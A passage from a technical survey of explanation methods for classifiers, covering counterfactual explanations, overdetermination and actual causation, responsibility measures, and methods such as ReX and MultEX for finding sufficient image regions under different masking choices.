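| | ECCCo | 0.243 | 0.420 |

For the ordinary networks that predict house prices, ECCCo gives the most faithful but least plausible counterfactuals. REVISE makes counterfactuals look realistic but hardly brings them closer to what the networks have learned. This conflict between faithfulness and plausibility almost disappears for networks that have also learned to model the data, where REVISE is as faithful as ECCCo. So a generator is less likely to mislead when the classifier has learned what realistic members of each class look like.

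The evidence for images is weaker. On the digits, all three methods have nearly the same unfaithfulness, and their scores differ by only 0.001 for a more advanced classifier. ECCCo also has an advantage on this measure because it lowers the same energy that the program uses to generate the comparison images. Altmeyer and colleagues note that the result depends on the distance measure and that the test requires a classifier with a gradient.

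*Looking in the mirror* (2025) also raises the concern that explanations from recent image methods may not match the classifier's decision logic. Zeng and colleagues' reported measures for FiRe do not test for this. FiRe limits the problem by copying everything outside the patch from the original photograph and by using the classifier's gradient to choose the patch. However, the generator can still add details inside the patch that the classifier ignores.

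Researchers can also change the classifier. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and van Deursen, 2026) generates counterfactuals while a model is learning and trains it to bring what it learns closer to plausible counterfactuals. The resulting models give better counterfactuals and are more resistant to adversarial attacks. Oueslati and colleagues build the classifier into the diffusion model, where it first predicts concepts that people can recognise and switch on or off. Both approaches help people design new systems, but they can't explain a classifier already in use because they replace it with a different one.

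DeX, the method in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025), explains why a classifier labels a photograph private, and does so without generating an image. The paper lists the usual problems with generators, including visual artefacts, missing objects and inherited biases. DeX describes the photograph in words, picks out elements such as "woman" or "romantic moment", and subtracts the direction for one or more of them from the list of numbers that the classifier receives. If the classifier then labels the photograph public, those words are the explanation. We know exactly how the classifier labels the altered numbers, but they may not match those of a real photograph without the woman. When Baia and Cavallaro removed "baby" from one image's numbers, its similarity to "one year old" also fell.

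## Decisions with several sufficient causes

Two vandals throw rocks at a window. The rocks arrive at the same moment, and either would have broken the glass by itself. A court might apply the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause of the damage if the damage would not have happened without it. Under this test, neither throw counts as a cause, because the other rock would have broken the window anyway.

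Philosophers call this overdetermination. In standard usage, the term covers causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to (*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, 2017). Such cases are difficult for theories that define causes through counterfactuals (*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, 2024).

Classifiers have the same problem. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has high debts or is a woman, and a woman with high debts applies. Changing either feature alone doesn't change the decision, so an auditor who changes only the sex in her file will see no effect, even though the lender refuses every woman who applies.

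### A rule with a backup

Suppose a lender uses the rule "refuse if D and (I or E)", where D means high debts, I means low income and E means short employment. All three are true of an applicant. The table shows the lender's decision if some of them become false.

| What changes | Is D true? | Is I or E true? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | yes | yes | refuse |
| D | no | yes | accept |
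| I | yes | yes | refuse |
| E | yes | yes | refuse |
| I and E | yes | no | accept |

The smallest groups of features whose change can switch the class, called minimal counterfactual sets, are {D} and {I, E}. Changing D and I together would also switch the class, but {D, I} is not minimal because changing D alone is enough.

We can also ask which sets of features guarantee the refusal if they keep their actual values. With D and I both true, the lender refuses whatever E is, and with D and E both true, it refuses whatever I is. The refusal is overdetermined because there are two sufficient sets, {D, I} and {D, E}.

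A search for the fewest changes returns {D}, which gives the explanation "If your debts had not been high, you would have got the loan." This is true, but the applicant may conclude that her income and employment played no part. Changing only one of them would seem to confirm this, because she would still be refused. Only the set {I, E} shows that either feature is enough for a refusal while her debts are high, and that changing both would get her the loan. She needs to know this if she cannot reduce her debts. A method that forbids combinations it has already found, like the one by Ustun and colleagues, would return {I, E} next.

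### Each list determines the other

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that we can work out all the sufficient sets from the minimal counterfactual sets, and vice versa. A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it does. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal counterfactual sets, and the same holds in reverse.

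In the example, a set that hits both {D} and {I, E} must contain D and at least one of I and E, so the minimal ones are {D, I} and {D, E}. To hit both {D, I} and {D, E}, we can take D alone, or I and E together.

Ignatiev and colleagues derive the theorem from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. It also has a short direct proof, based on the fact that a set of features guarantees the class exactly when no change to the other features can switch it.

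1. Suppose a set *S* misses some minimal counterfactual set *C*. Then all of *C* is free to change, so the class can switch and *S* does not secure it.
2. Suppose *S* does not secure the class. Then some change outside *S* switches it, and the changed features include a minimal counterfactual set that *S* misses.
3. So the sets that secure the class are exactly those that hit every minimal counterfactual set. The minimal ones are the sufficient sets.
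4. Conversely, suppose a set *C* misses some sufficient set. That set keeps its values and secures the class, so changing *C* cannot switch it. If *C* cannot switch the class, then the features outside *C* secure it, and they include a sufficient set that *C* misses. So the minimal counterfactual sets are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets.

As Ignatiev and colleagues mention, changing a single feature can therefore switch the class if and only if that feature belongs to every sufficient set, as D does.

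A decision is overdetermined exactly when some minimal counterfactual set has more than one feature. A sufficient set must share at least one feature with every counterfactual set. If each minimal counterfactual set has only one feature, the only minimal sufficient set therefore consists of all those features. If a minimal counterfactual set contains both I and E, neither is superfluous, so one minimal sufficient set shares only I with it and another shares only E.

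A one-feature counterfactual therefore cannot show whether the decision has several sufficient causes. A counterfactual that changes several features does not always show this either, because a search that minimises straight-line distance may change two features when changing one would be enough.

### When the duality holds

The lists of counterfactual sets and sufficient sets must allow the same changes. The invented lender from earlier (income in thousands + 3 × years in job − 6 × open loans, with a threshold of 45) refused an applicant with £30,000, two years and one loan. If her income and her years in the job can rise without limit, raising either one enough would get her accepted, but paying off the loan alone would not. The minimal counterfactual sets are therefore {income} and {years}. The only minimal sufficient set is {income, years}, so the refusal is not overdetermined.

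If we count only changes she could make in the next two years, her income could rise to £41,000, her time in the job could rise to four years, and she could pay off the loan. No single change is enough, since the scores would be 41, 36 and 36. Changing income and either of the other two would give 47, which is enough, but changing years and the loan would give only 42. The minimal counterfactual sets are now {income, years} and {income, loans}, and the sufficient sets are {income} and {years, loans}. Allowing fewer changes has made the same refusal overdetermined.

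The proof works for any fixed set of permitted inputs. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) shows that the duality still holds when only inputs within a given distance of the original are permitted.

The duality also requires that a counterfactual may lead to any class other than the predicted one. In Amgoud and Cooper's example, the day is freezing and the classifier chose the cinema for a friend who likes reading. To get the mountain instead, we must change her favourite activity to skiing, so {activity} is the only minimal counterfactual set for "mountain". But her liking for reading guarantees only that the classifier won't choose the mountain, since on a hot day it would choose the beach rather than the cinema. The duality holds again if we treat all the classes other than the desired one as a single class.

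Programs often test whether a region of an image is sufficient by masking everything else at once, but the class can still change when more of the image becomes visible. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives an example in which a small patch of a photograph is enough for a network to return "ladybug". With a few more pixels visible, the network returns a kind of newt, but for the whole photograph it returns "ladybug" again. Masking everything except the patch and those few pixels therefore switches the class, although the masked region does not overlap with the patch. Kelly and Chockler prove that if a classifier is monotonic, meaning that it never loses the class when more of the image becomes visible, a sufficient patch must overlap with any region whose masking switches the class. For other classifiers, the patch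 has to pass a stricter test to guarantee this overlap, such as keeping the class however much of the rest is masked.

### How common overdetermination is

Ignatiev and colleagues listed every sufficient set for each case in six datasets, using classifiers that combine many small decision trees. The average number per case was 1.8 for the lending data, 2.5 for Compas, 9.4 for Adult and 59.2 for the German data. All six averages were above one, so every dataset contained overdetermined decisions. But the number of sufficient sets can exceed the number of separate reasons, because the sets can overlap, as {D, I} and {D, E} do.

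The minimal counterfactual sets averaged 1.4 to 3.6 features, depending on the dataset, and many had only one. Someone who receives only the smallest change will therefore often see just one feature, even if the decision has many sufficient sets.

Another classifier had to distinguish real handwritten digits from generated ones. For a real 6, changing any one of many pixels near the edge switched the classifier's decision, apparently because the generator tended to leave grey pixels there. Some influential pixels in the middle switched the decision only when two were changed together.

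### Actual causes

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test that works better for the case of the two vandals. An act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome, so each vandal's throw is a cause. For a classifier, a feature passes the test if it is in at least one sufficient set, as D, I and E are here. By the duality, these are also the features in at least one minimal counterfactual set.

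Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual cause, meaning what caused a particular event, in terms of equations that determine each variable from others. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, relates it to Wright's test and gives conditions under which the two agree. The version now in common use comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

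1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. The outcome would not have occurred if these facts had been different in some way and certain other facts, possibly none, had stayed as they actually were.
3. No smaller part of the set meets condition 2.

Holding other facts fixed matters only if the change would otherwise alter them. Changing one of a classifier's input features does not change the others. The actual causes of a classifier's decision are therefore exactly its minimal counterfactual sets, as Kelly and Chockler prove. For the refused applicant, these sets are {D} and {I, E}.

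Under the 2015 definition, the two throws together are one actual cause of the broken window, and each throw is only part of it. Earlier versions counted each throw as a cause by itself, because they also allowed us to suppose that the other vandal had not thrown. Halpern sees some merit in counting them separately, but the 2015 version can distinguish cases where either event is enough from cases where both are necessary.

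In one of his examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kilograms, and the fish die. What counts as a cause depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish.

| Lethal amount | Sufficient sets | Actual causes |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | {A, B} | {A}; {B} |
| 80 kg | {A} | {A} |
| 50 kg | {A}; {B} | {A, B} |

If it takes 120 kilograms of waste to kill the fish, both companies' pollution is needed (joint necessity), and the but-for test correctly identifies both as causes. If it takes 50 kilograms, either company's waste is enough, so the deaths are overdetermined and the test identifies neither. If it takes 80 kilograms, company B's waste makes no difference, although Halpern notes that the law would typically still call it a contributing cause.

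A lender's threshold works similarly. If an applicant misses it narrowly, changing any one of several features may be enough. If she misses it by a lot, there may be no single feature that can make up the difference, in which case the refusal is overdetermined.

### Preemption

Suppose instead that Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if hers had not. The but-for test again implies that Suzy's throw was not a cause, but here almost everyone would say that she broke the bottle and Billy did not. This is a case of preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and prevents a backup from doing so.

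Halpern's definition gives the expected answer if the model includes a variable for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit it. If we hold this fixed and suppose Suzy had not thrown, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not, because there are no facts we could hold fixed that would make the bottle survive if only he had not thrown. If the model records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, this case has the same structure as that of the two vandals.

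The same limit applies to tests of a classifier's inputs and outputs. One program might apply the rule "refuse if A or B" by checking A first and reading B only if A is false. Another might always read both. When A and B are both true, A preempts B in the first program, and the refusal is overdetermined in the second. But the two programs return the same decision for every applicant, so a counterfactual explanation based only on those decisions will be the same for both.

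*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* argues that redundancy is very common in neural networks. It gives the example of backup heads, components of language models that take over a task when researchers disable the component that normally does it. Disabling one component at a time can therefore miss causes inside a network, just as changing one feature at a time can miss causes in its input.

Preemption could also occur among the inputs. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) imagine two coupled pixels, where switching on the first turns off the second even if the second has power. They consider it generally unrealistic to treat pixels as independent, because if some pixels show a cat's ear, those below should show its eye. But in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue that independence is accurate for images as data,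 since covering one part of a photograph does not change the rest. The correlations between pixels come from the animal in front of the camera. This supports treating pixels as independent when a program edits an image file, but not when asking how the scene could have been different.

### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure of how much each part of an actual cause mattered. For a classifier with independent features, a feature's degree of responsibility is 1/*k*, where *k* is the size of the smallest minimal counterfactual set that contains it, or 0 if no such set contains it. For the refused applicant, D has a responsibility of 1, and I and E each have 1/2.

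"Responsibility and Blame" uses an election as its main example. If a candidate wins 6–5, changing any one of her supporters' votes would have made her lose, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1. If she wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote could decide the result, so each has a responsibility of 1/(5+1), or 1/6.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that these numbers do not behave like probabilities. They also are not shares of a total, since they add up to 6 in the close election, 11/6 in the unanimous one, and 2 for the refused applicant. A feature's number can be low simply because many other features would have led to the same decision. If a lender refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs and an applicant has all ten, each sign has a responsibility of only 1/10, although any one of them would have been enough.

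Chockler, Kelly and colleagues use a different quantity, sufficient responsibility, to guide their search for sufficient regions of an image. A feature's sufficient responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains it. The table compares the two measures for cases where every feature in the rule is true.

| Rule | Feature | Responsibility | Sufficient responsibility |
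|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if D and (I or E) | D | 1 | 1/2 |
| | I or E | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Refuse if any of ten signs is present | each sign | 1/10 | 1 |
| Refuse only if all ten signs are present | each sign | 1 | 1/10 |

A feature has high responsibility if it needs few other features to switch the decision, and high sufficient responsibility if it needs few others to secure the decision. It is therefore important to know which measure a reported "responsibility score" refers to.

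### From causes to explanations

An actual cause belongs to one situation, but we usually want an explanation to hold more widely. *Explaining Image Classifiers* uses a definition from a 2016 book by Halpern, which applies to a chosen collection of situations. For a classifier, each situation is an input. A set of feature values explains an outcome if it meets these conditions:

- *Sufficiency.* Setting the features to these values secures the outcome in every situation in the collection.
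- *Necessity.* Wherever the values and the outcome occur together, at least one of the values is part of an actual cause. The other parts of that cause may lie outside the explanation.
- *Minimality.* No smaller set of values meets the first two conditions.

The values and the outcome must also occur together in at least one of the situations.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the first two conditions with a dry forest and three arsonists. In one situation, a single match is enough to burn the forest down, and arsonists 1 and 2 each drop one. Another is the same except that arsonist 3 also drops a match. In a third, the fire needs two matches, and arsonists 1 and 3 each drop one.

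If arsonists 1 and 2 both drop matches, the forest burns in all three situations. When only those two drop matches, their two matches together are the actual cause. When all three arsonists drop matches, the actual cause is all three matches together, because the forest would survive only if no match were dropped. The matches of arsonists 1 and 2 still meet the necessity condition, which allows the cause to include the third match. They cannot explain the fire in the last situation, because arsonist 2 dropped nothing.

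Chockler and Halpern do not check minimality here, and it fails with only these three situations. Arsonist 1's match would be enough by itself, because arsonist 3 always drops another when the fire needs two. We can repair the example by adding a situation in which the fire needs two matches and nobody drops any.

They correct earlier work on the necessity condition. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues meant to use Halpern's definition, but required some subset of the explanation to be an actual cause by itself. When three arsonists each drop a match, this requirement rules out the matches of arsonists 1 and 2 as an explanation, because no subset of those two matches is the whole cause.

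The difference matters most when several causes would each have been enough. Suppose three people all vote for a candidate who needs only one vote to win. Under Halpern's definition, any one of the votes explains the win. Under the stricter condition, only the three votes together do, because together they are the only actual cause. Similarly, a cat's ears and nose might be enough for the label "cat", as might its tail and hind paws, or its front paws and fur. Halpern's definition allows each of these three explanations, but the stricter condition allows only one that combines them all.

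For the applicant with high debts (D), low income (I) and short employment (E), {D, I} and {D, E} qualify under both definitions, because D alone is an actual cause whenever this lender refuses. For the rule "refuse if A or B", {A} and {B} each qualify under Halpern's definition, but only {A, B} qualifies under the stricter one.

Chockler and Halpern also prove that if a classifier's features are independent, its output class can change, and the collection includes every possible input, then the necessity condition follows from the other requirements. In that case, Halpern's explanations of a decision are its sufficient sets.

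### Partial explanations and explanations of absence

Few parts of a photograph would guarantee the label "cat" in every possible image, so Chockler and Halpern allow partial explanations, described by two probabilities. The first, *α*, is the probability that the necessity condition holds, given that the values and the outcome occur together. The second, *β*, is the probability that setting the features to these values produces the outcome. If all eight combinations of D, I and E are equally likely, D alone is a partial explanation of refusal with *α* = 1 and *β* = 3/4. *β* is 3/4 because the lender refuses three of the four kinds of applicant with high debts.

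These probabilities can mislead if one class is rare. Hardly anyone has a brain tumour, so in scans from the general population, a single ordinary pixel could score highly as an explanation of "no tumour". Chockler and Halpern propose using only scans from patients with a suspected tumour, and requiring both probabilities to be very close to 1. The explanation would then have to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites.

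They also suggest a simpler explanation for cases where we know the minimum size of a tumour. The explanation is a net of pixels that cannot belong to a tumour, spaced so closely that no tumour would fit between them. In terms of the duality, the net is a hitting set, because any tumour would have had to change at least one of the net's pixels.

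## Finding every sufficient region of an image

Several parts of a photograph may each be enough for a classifier to label it. For example, a classifier might return "starfish" when shown any one of a starfish's arms. Such regions are harder to list than the sufficient sets of a loan application, because a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels and most image networks are too large for a logical solver. Researchers instead hide parts of the photograph and run the network again.

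### The masking test

A program tests whether a region is sufficient by keeping the region's pixels, replacing all the others with a masking value such as zero, and running the classifier. If the class is the same as for the whole image, the region is sufficient for that masking value. It is minimal if no smaller part of it is also sufficient. If the classifier returns the same class even for a fully masked image, the only minimal region is the empty one.

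One run of the classifier shows whether a region is sufficient, but showing that the region is minimal can take far more. If the classifier is monotonic, revealing more of the image never makes it lose the class. The program can then hide each of the region's pixels on its own, and if the class changes every time, no smaller part of the region is sufficient. This takes 2,000 runs for a region of 2,000 pixels. With other classifiers, hiding a second pixel may restore the class, so the program might have to test all 2²⁰⁰⁰ subsets of the region's pixels.

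Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a region is a minimal sufficient region is co-NP-complete in general. Given a smaller part that is also sufficient, one can quickly show that the region is not minimal, but every known way of confirming that no such part exists can become impractically slow. Their proof turns a logical formula into an artificial classifier with one pixel for each variable. The whole image is a minimal sufficient region for this classifier exactly when no choice of values makes the formula true, and checking that is a standard co-NP-complete problem.

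The number of sufficient regions can also be very large. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) describe a classifier that checks whether at least half of an image's pixels are green. If every pixel is green, any half of the pixels is a minimal sufficient region. An image with ten pixels has 252 such halves, and an image with *n* pixels has "*n* choose *n*/2" (a binomial coefficient). They prove that no image with *n* pixels can have more minimal sufficient regions. Practical programs therefore find some of the sufficient regions but cannot guarantee that they have found them all.

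### Structured attention graphs

Hiding or showing whole squares of the image can shrink the search. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and looked for small groups of patches that were sufficient for VGGNet, an image network from 2014. They searched the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. A group is sufficient if it keeps at least 90% of the network's original confidence, which is the probability the network gives to the class. If the network is 80% confident in "goldfinch" for the whole photograph, it must be at least 72% confident for the visible patches alone.

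Even 49 patches allow 2⁴⁹ combinations, or about 563 trillion. Shitole and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which follows only the most promising groups. Their widest search works as follows:

1. An attribution method gives every patch a weight. The 15 patches with the highest weights become the first 15 groups.
2. For each group, the program tries adding each of the 15 highest-weighted patches that the group does not yet contain. This gives up to 225 candidates.
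3. It runs the network on every candidate and keeps the 15 with the highest confidence.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the groups reach the 90% threshold.

For 80% of the images, the search found a sufficient group of ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the picture. Two standard attribution methods, Grad-CAM and I-GOS, found one that small for only about half of the images. VGGNet can therefore often recognise an object from a small part of the photograph.

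The number of separate regions in an image is less clear. Shitole and colleagues report that the widest search found an average of 1.87 groups per image with no patch in common, and that the most frequent number was two. But their breakdown of the same search gives one group for 79% of images, two for 15%, three for 2% and four for 1%. The two tables are inconsistent, because the breakdown implies an average of about 1.2 and a most frequent number of one. To raise the average to 1.87, the remaining 3% of images would need to average more than 20 groups, which the reported variance of 1.01 rules out.

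The breakdown is probably closer to the truth. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening later ran the same program on 3,923 ImageNet photographs with VGG19, a version of VGGNet. It found only one region for 83% of them, and an average of 1.25 regions per photograph. Shitole and colleagues' claim that images have about two separate explanations on average therefore has weak support, although many images clearly have more than one.

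To display the results, the program selects three groups that overlap as little as possible. It then removes one patch at a time and shows how far the confidence falls, stopping along any branch where it drops below 40%. The diagram is called a structured attention graph, and Shitole and colleagues also tested it on people. In one example, VGGNet labelled a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart" because of a fence. Its confidence was 52% with only the fence visible and more than 83% with the fence's reflection visible too, so the reflection contributed to the mistake, although it was not enough by itself.

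### ReX

A fixed grid can cut an important detail in half or force a region to include unnecessary pixels. ReX, the program by Chockler and colleagues, divides each image at random and subdivides only the parts that matter. It does not need access to the network's gradient or other internals.

1. *Partition.* ReX cuts the image into four rectangles at random positions.
2. *Test combinations.* It leaves each combination of rectangles visible and masks the rest. Four rectangles have 15 non-empty combinations, and one of them is the whole image, so this takes 14 runs.
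3. *Score.* A rectangle that is sufficient alone gets a score of 1. If it takes two rectangles together, each gets 1/2. This is the sufficient responsibility from the previous section, applied to rectangles.
4. *Refine.* ReX divides the rectangles in a successful combination into four again and repeats the test. If the combination has two rectangles, it keeps one fully visible while it divides the other, then swaps them. It stops when the pieces have fewer than ten pixels or all have the same score.
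5. *Repeat and rank.* ReX starts again from new random partitions, 20 in all by default. It spreads each piece's score evenly over its pixels, averages over the partitions and ranks the pixels.
6. *Add pixels.* Starting with a fully masked image, it reveals pixels in order of rank until the network returns the original class.

The image is partitioned repeatedly because one unlucky partition can hide the pattern. If the important detail is in the exact centre, four equal quarters may all get the same score. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, one partition gave only a crude map. After 100 partitions, the highest scores were around the rear tyre, with a lower peak on the other side of the person. The rear tyre was sufficient for "bus", and so was a region combining the front tyre with a sliver of the rear one.

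The final region is sufficient against the chosen background, because ReX has tested it. It is only approximately minimal, because ReX never checks whether later pixels have made an earlier one unnecessary. The smallest sufficient region is therefore at most this size.

Kelly and Chockler measured these regions for three networks on three datasets. ReX's regions covered about 4% of the image on average, and regions built from LIME's ranking covered about 14%. But the average depends heavily on the network. In ImageNet tests by Chockler and colleagues, the regions covered 3.3% for ResNet50, a standard network, and 16.9% for a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

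An image's sufficient region depends on the network as well as the photograph. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) ran ReX on 15 networks with the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average region ranged from 5% of the image for the largest ConvNext and EVA networks to 25% for one Inception network. The location also varied. For a photograph of a seashell, most of the networks shown had regions near the top of the shell, but one had a tiny region elsewhere. The five best networks all mistook a grey fox for a hyena, and none of their regions included the black-striped tail by which a person might recognise the fox.

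A common test of attribution maps is misleading when an image has several sufficient regions. The test masks pixels from the highest score to the lowest and treats a rapid fall in the classifier's confidence as a sign of a good map. ReX found four separate sufficient regions in a photograph of a starfish. Masking one leaves three others, so confidence falls slowly. ReX's map of the starfish scored 0.32 on this test, where lower is supposed to be better, and its map of a bison image with one sufficient region scored 0.10. Chockler and colleagues conclude that this score is not a reliable measure of quality. A map that left out three of the starfish's four regions could even score better.

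### MultEX

ReX's last step usually returns only one region. MultEX, by Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, uses the same map of scores to find several. It places a circular "searchlight" at a random position and masks everything outside it. If the network does not return the original class, MultEX enlarges the circle a few times. If that fails, it resets the circle to its original size and moves it towards pixels with higher scores. Once the network returns the original class, MultEX rebuilds the region inside the circle from the highest-ranked pixels, leaving out unnecessary ones.

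MultEX repeats this from other starting positions, so it can find a weaker peak on the map even when a higher one exists elsewhere. It then picks the largest collection of regions that overlap by no more than the user allows.

One of its results shows why a single region can be misleading. ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "tennis racket". MultEX found two sufficient regions that included parts of the racket, each with a confidence of about 0.23, and a third that contained only part of the player's shorts, with a slightly higher confidence of 0.25. Someone who saw only a region on the racket would have thought that the network recognised rackets sensibly. The shorts suggest that it has also learned to associate tennis clothes with the label, so it might apply the label to a photograph without a racket. To confirm this, we would have to test it on photographs of players without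 rackets.

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening criticise the threshold in structured attention graphs because it is relative to the original confidence. If a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.30 for the whole photograph, a region with 0.27 for "dog" passes, even if the network gives "cat" 0.50 for the same region. MultEX accepts a region only if the original class has the highest probability. In their tests on ResNet50 and ImageNet, 94% of the regions they checked from the graph search met this condition at the usual 90% threshold. At a threshold of 1%, only 2% did, and for one region the original class ranked 831st.

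Shitole and colleagues did not use the 1% threshold in their program, so the 94% is the fairer figure. MultEX's condition can also be loose, because with a thousand classes the top class can have a very low probability, and MultEX sets no minimum by default. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, a region was sufficient for "washbasin" at a confidence of 0.04, although the network's confidence for the whole photograph was 0.60.

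The choice of condition strongly affects the number of regions. The table shows the share of about 3,900 ImageNet photographs in which each program found at least two non-overlapping regions, calculated from the counts by Chockler, Kelly and Kroening.

| Network | Graph search, 90% of confidence | MultEX, 90% of confidence | MultEX, no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 30% | 48% | 92% |
| ConvNext | 28% | 13% | 98% |
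| ViT | 10% | 5% | 31% |

With ResNet50, MultEX found several regions more often than the graph search, and its regions were smaller, averaging 8% of the image compared with 14%. With the other two networks and the same 90% requirement, MultEX found several regions less often than the graph search. For ViT, this may be because the network did not rank the original class first on some of the graph search's regions. That cannot explain the gap for ConvNext, which ranked the original class first on 99% of the regions checked. The paper's general claim that MultEX finds more explanations therefore holds for ResNet50 but not for every network.

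The difference between the last two columns is larger than any difference between the programs. ConvNext can identify almost every photograph from at least two separate regions, but it seldom reaches nearly its full confidence from more than one. The number of sufficient regions in an image therefore depends on whether a region must be sufficient for the label alone or for the label with a certain confidence.

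### Necessary and complete regions

If a program masks one of the starfish's sufficient regions, the label may stay the same because three others remain. Kelly and Chockler therefore distinguish three kinds of region:

- A *sufficient* region keeps the class when the program masks everything else.
- A *necessary* region changes the class when the program masks it and leaves everything else visible.
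- A *complete* region does both.

Each must also be minimal. A necessary region is a minimal counterfactual set for which masking is the only permitted change. Deciding whether a region meets any of these definitions is co-NP-complete. The previous section's results on sufficient and necessary sets also imply that, for a monotonic classifier, a complete region of the starfish must contain pixels from all four sufficient regions. Otherwise, masking it would leave one of them intact, and the classifier would still assign the same label.

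To find an approximately complete region, the program uses ReX's ranking to build two images at once. It reveals the highest-ranked pixels in a fully masked image and hides the same pixels in the original photograph. It stops when the network returns the original class for the first image and a different class for the second.

The class of the second image is the label the network gives to what remains after part of the original is hidden. For the ladybug from the previous section, this label was "leaf beetle". When the program hid an area around the muzzle in a photograph of a colobus monkey, the label became "guenon", another kind of monkey. The muzzle is therefore a plausible answer to "Why colobus and not guenon?", and nobody had to choose the contrast class in advance. But the masked patch may itself have affected the new label.

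Kelly and Chockler also look for complete regions, which have the same confidence as the whole photograph. With ReX's ranking, these covered about 53% of the image on average. For the washbasin, the complete region at first had a confidence of 0.76, higher than the original 0.60, and the program had to add pixels until 82% of the image was visible to lower it to the original level. The added pixels were labeled "washbasin" when shown alone, but they reduced the network's confidence when combined with the rest. The program requires the two confidences to agree to four decimal places, so a figure like 53% does not mean that half of the image is important to the label.

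### More visible pixels, different class

The ladybug patch that the network classified as a newt in the previous section shows that image networks are not monotonic. The patch was sufficient against one background but not against another that differed by only a few pixels (Kelly and Chockler give the number as both 10 and 20).

A stricter definition requires a region to keep the class against every background in a chosen collection. The collection could include plain colours, partly masked versions of the photograph and other photographs. Such a region can be larger than one tested against only one background. If the collection includes every possible image, the region must keep the class whatever the other pixels contain, which is the definition used in logic-based work such as that of Ignatiev and colleagues. Chockler and colleagues rejected this definition for ReX because they thought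 it gave much less intuitive explanations of images.

The average region size of 4% comes from tests with a masking value of zero. We can't infer from it how many of those regions would still be sufficient against a lawn, a beach or a different shade of grey.

### The choice of masking value

Kelly and colleagues point out that ReX sets masked pixels to zero after the photograph has gone through the network's usual preparation. If this preparation subtracts the average brightness, zero stands for a medium tone instead of black. Almost every masked image is also unlike the images the network was trained on, so they suggest that the size of a region partly reflects how well the network handles such images. Inception's large regions may mean that it relies on more of each object, or that large blank areas disrupt its classification.

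*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found direct evidence of such confusion in convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the whole picture. Masking any small part of an image could make them return the wrong class, apparently because they responded to the pattern of the mask instead of the part still visible. This made LIME's explanations inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports a similar skew in predictions about tumours, even when the masks avoided the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be. A region can therefore fail the masking test because of the mask, even though it contains enough evidence for the label.

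When Shitole and colleagues blurred the hidden part of each image instead of blacking it out, a given number of visible patches was sufficient for more of the images. They suggest that black patches create false boundaries that lower the network's confidence. Blurring may also help because it preserves the colours and rough shapes of the hidden part, so the visible patches no longer have to be sufficient alone.

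A third option is inpainting, in which a generator fills the hidden part with plausible content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) recommends it because masked and blurred images look so unlike real ones. But the generator can restore the hidden object. In an example from *Inpainting Insights* (2026), the generator painted three hidden rose hips back in from traces left around the edge of the mask. Extending the mask by a few pixels removed these traces. The generator then filled the gap with background, and the classifier's confidence fell sharply.

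Inpainting could cause the opposite problem in a test of sufficiency. If only a wing is visible and the generator paints a bird around it, the classifier may return "bird" because of the painted parts. No masking value is neutral, so testing each region with several values and reporting which ones it passes under would be more informative.

### Medical scans with one sufficient region

Photographs of everyday objects often have several sufficient regions, but this may be rare in other kinds of image. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, a study from September 2026, applied ReX to brain scans and photographs of skin lesions, and reports that no image in either dataset had more than one explanation. This is probably because a scan often shows a single tumour, whereas a bus has several recognisable parts. The number of regions also depends on the classifier and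 the masking value, so this result does not show that medical images never have more than one.

The study uses these regions to build counterfactual images without a generator. For a scan that the classifier labels healthy, the program finds the most similar scan labelled diseased and looks up its sufficient or complete region. It places a small rectangle at the corresponding position in the healthy scan and gradually moves the pixel values inside the rectangle towards values from the diseased region. If the class does not change, it tries a larger rectangle.

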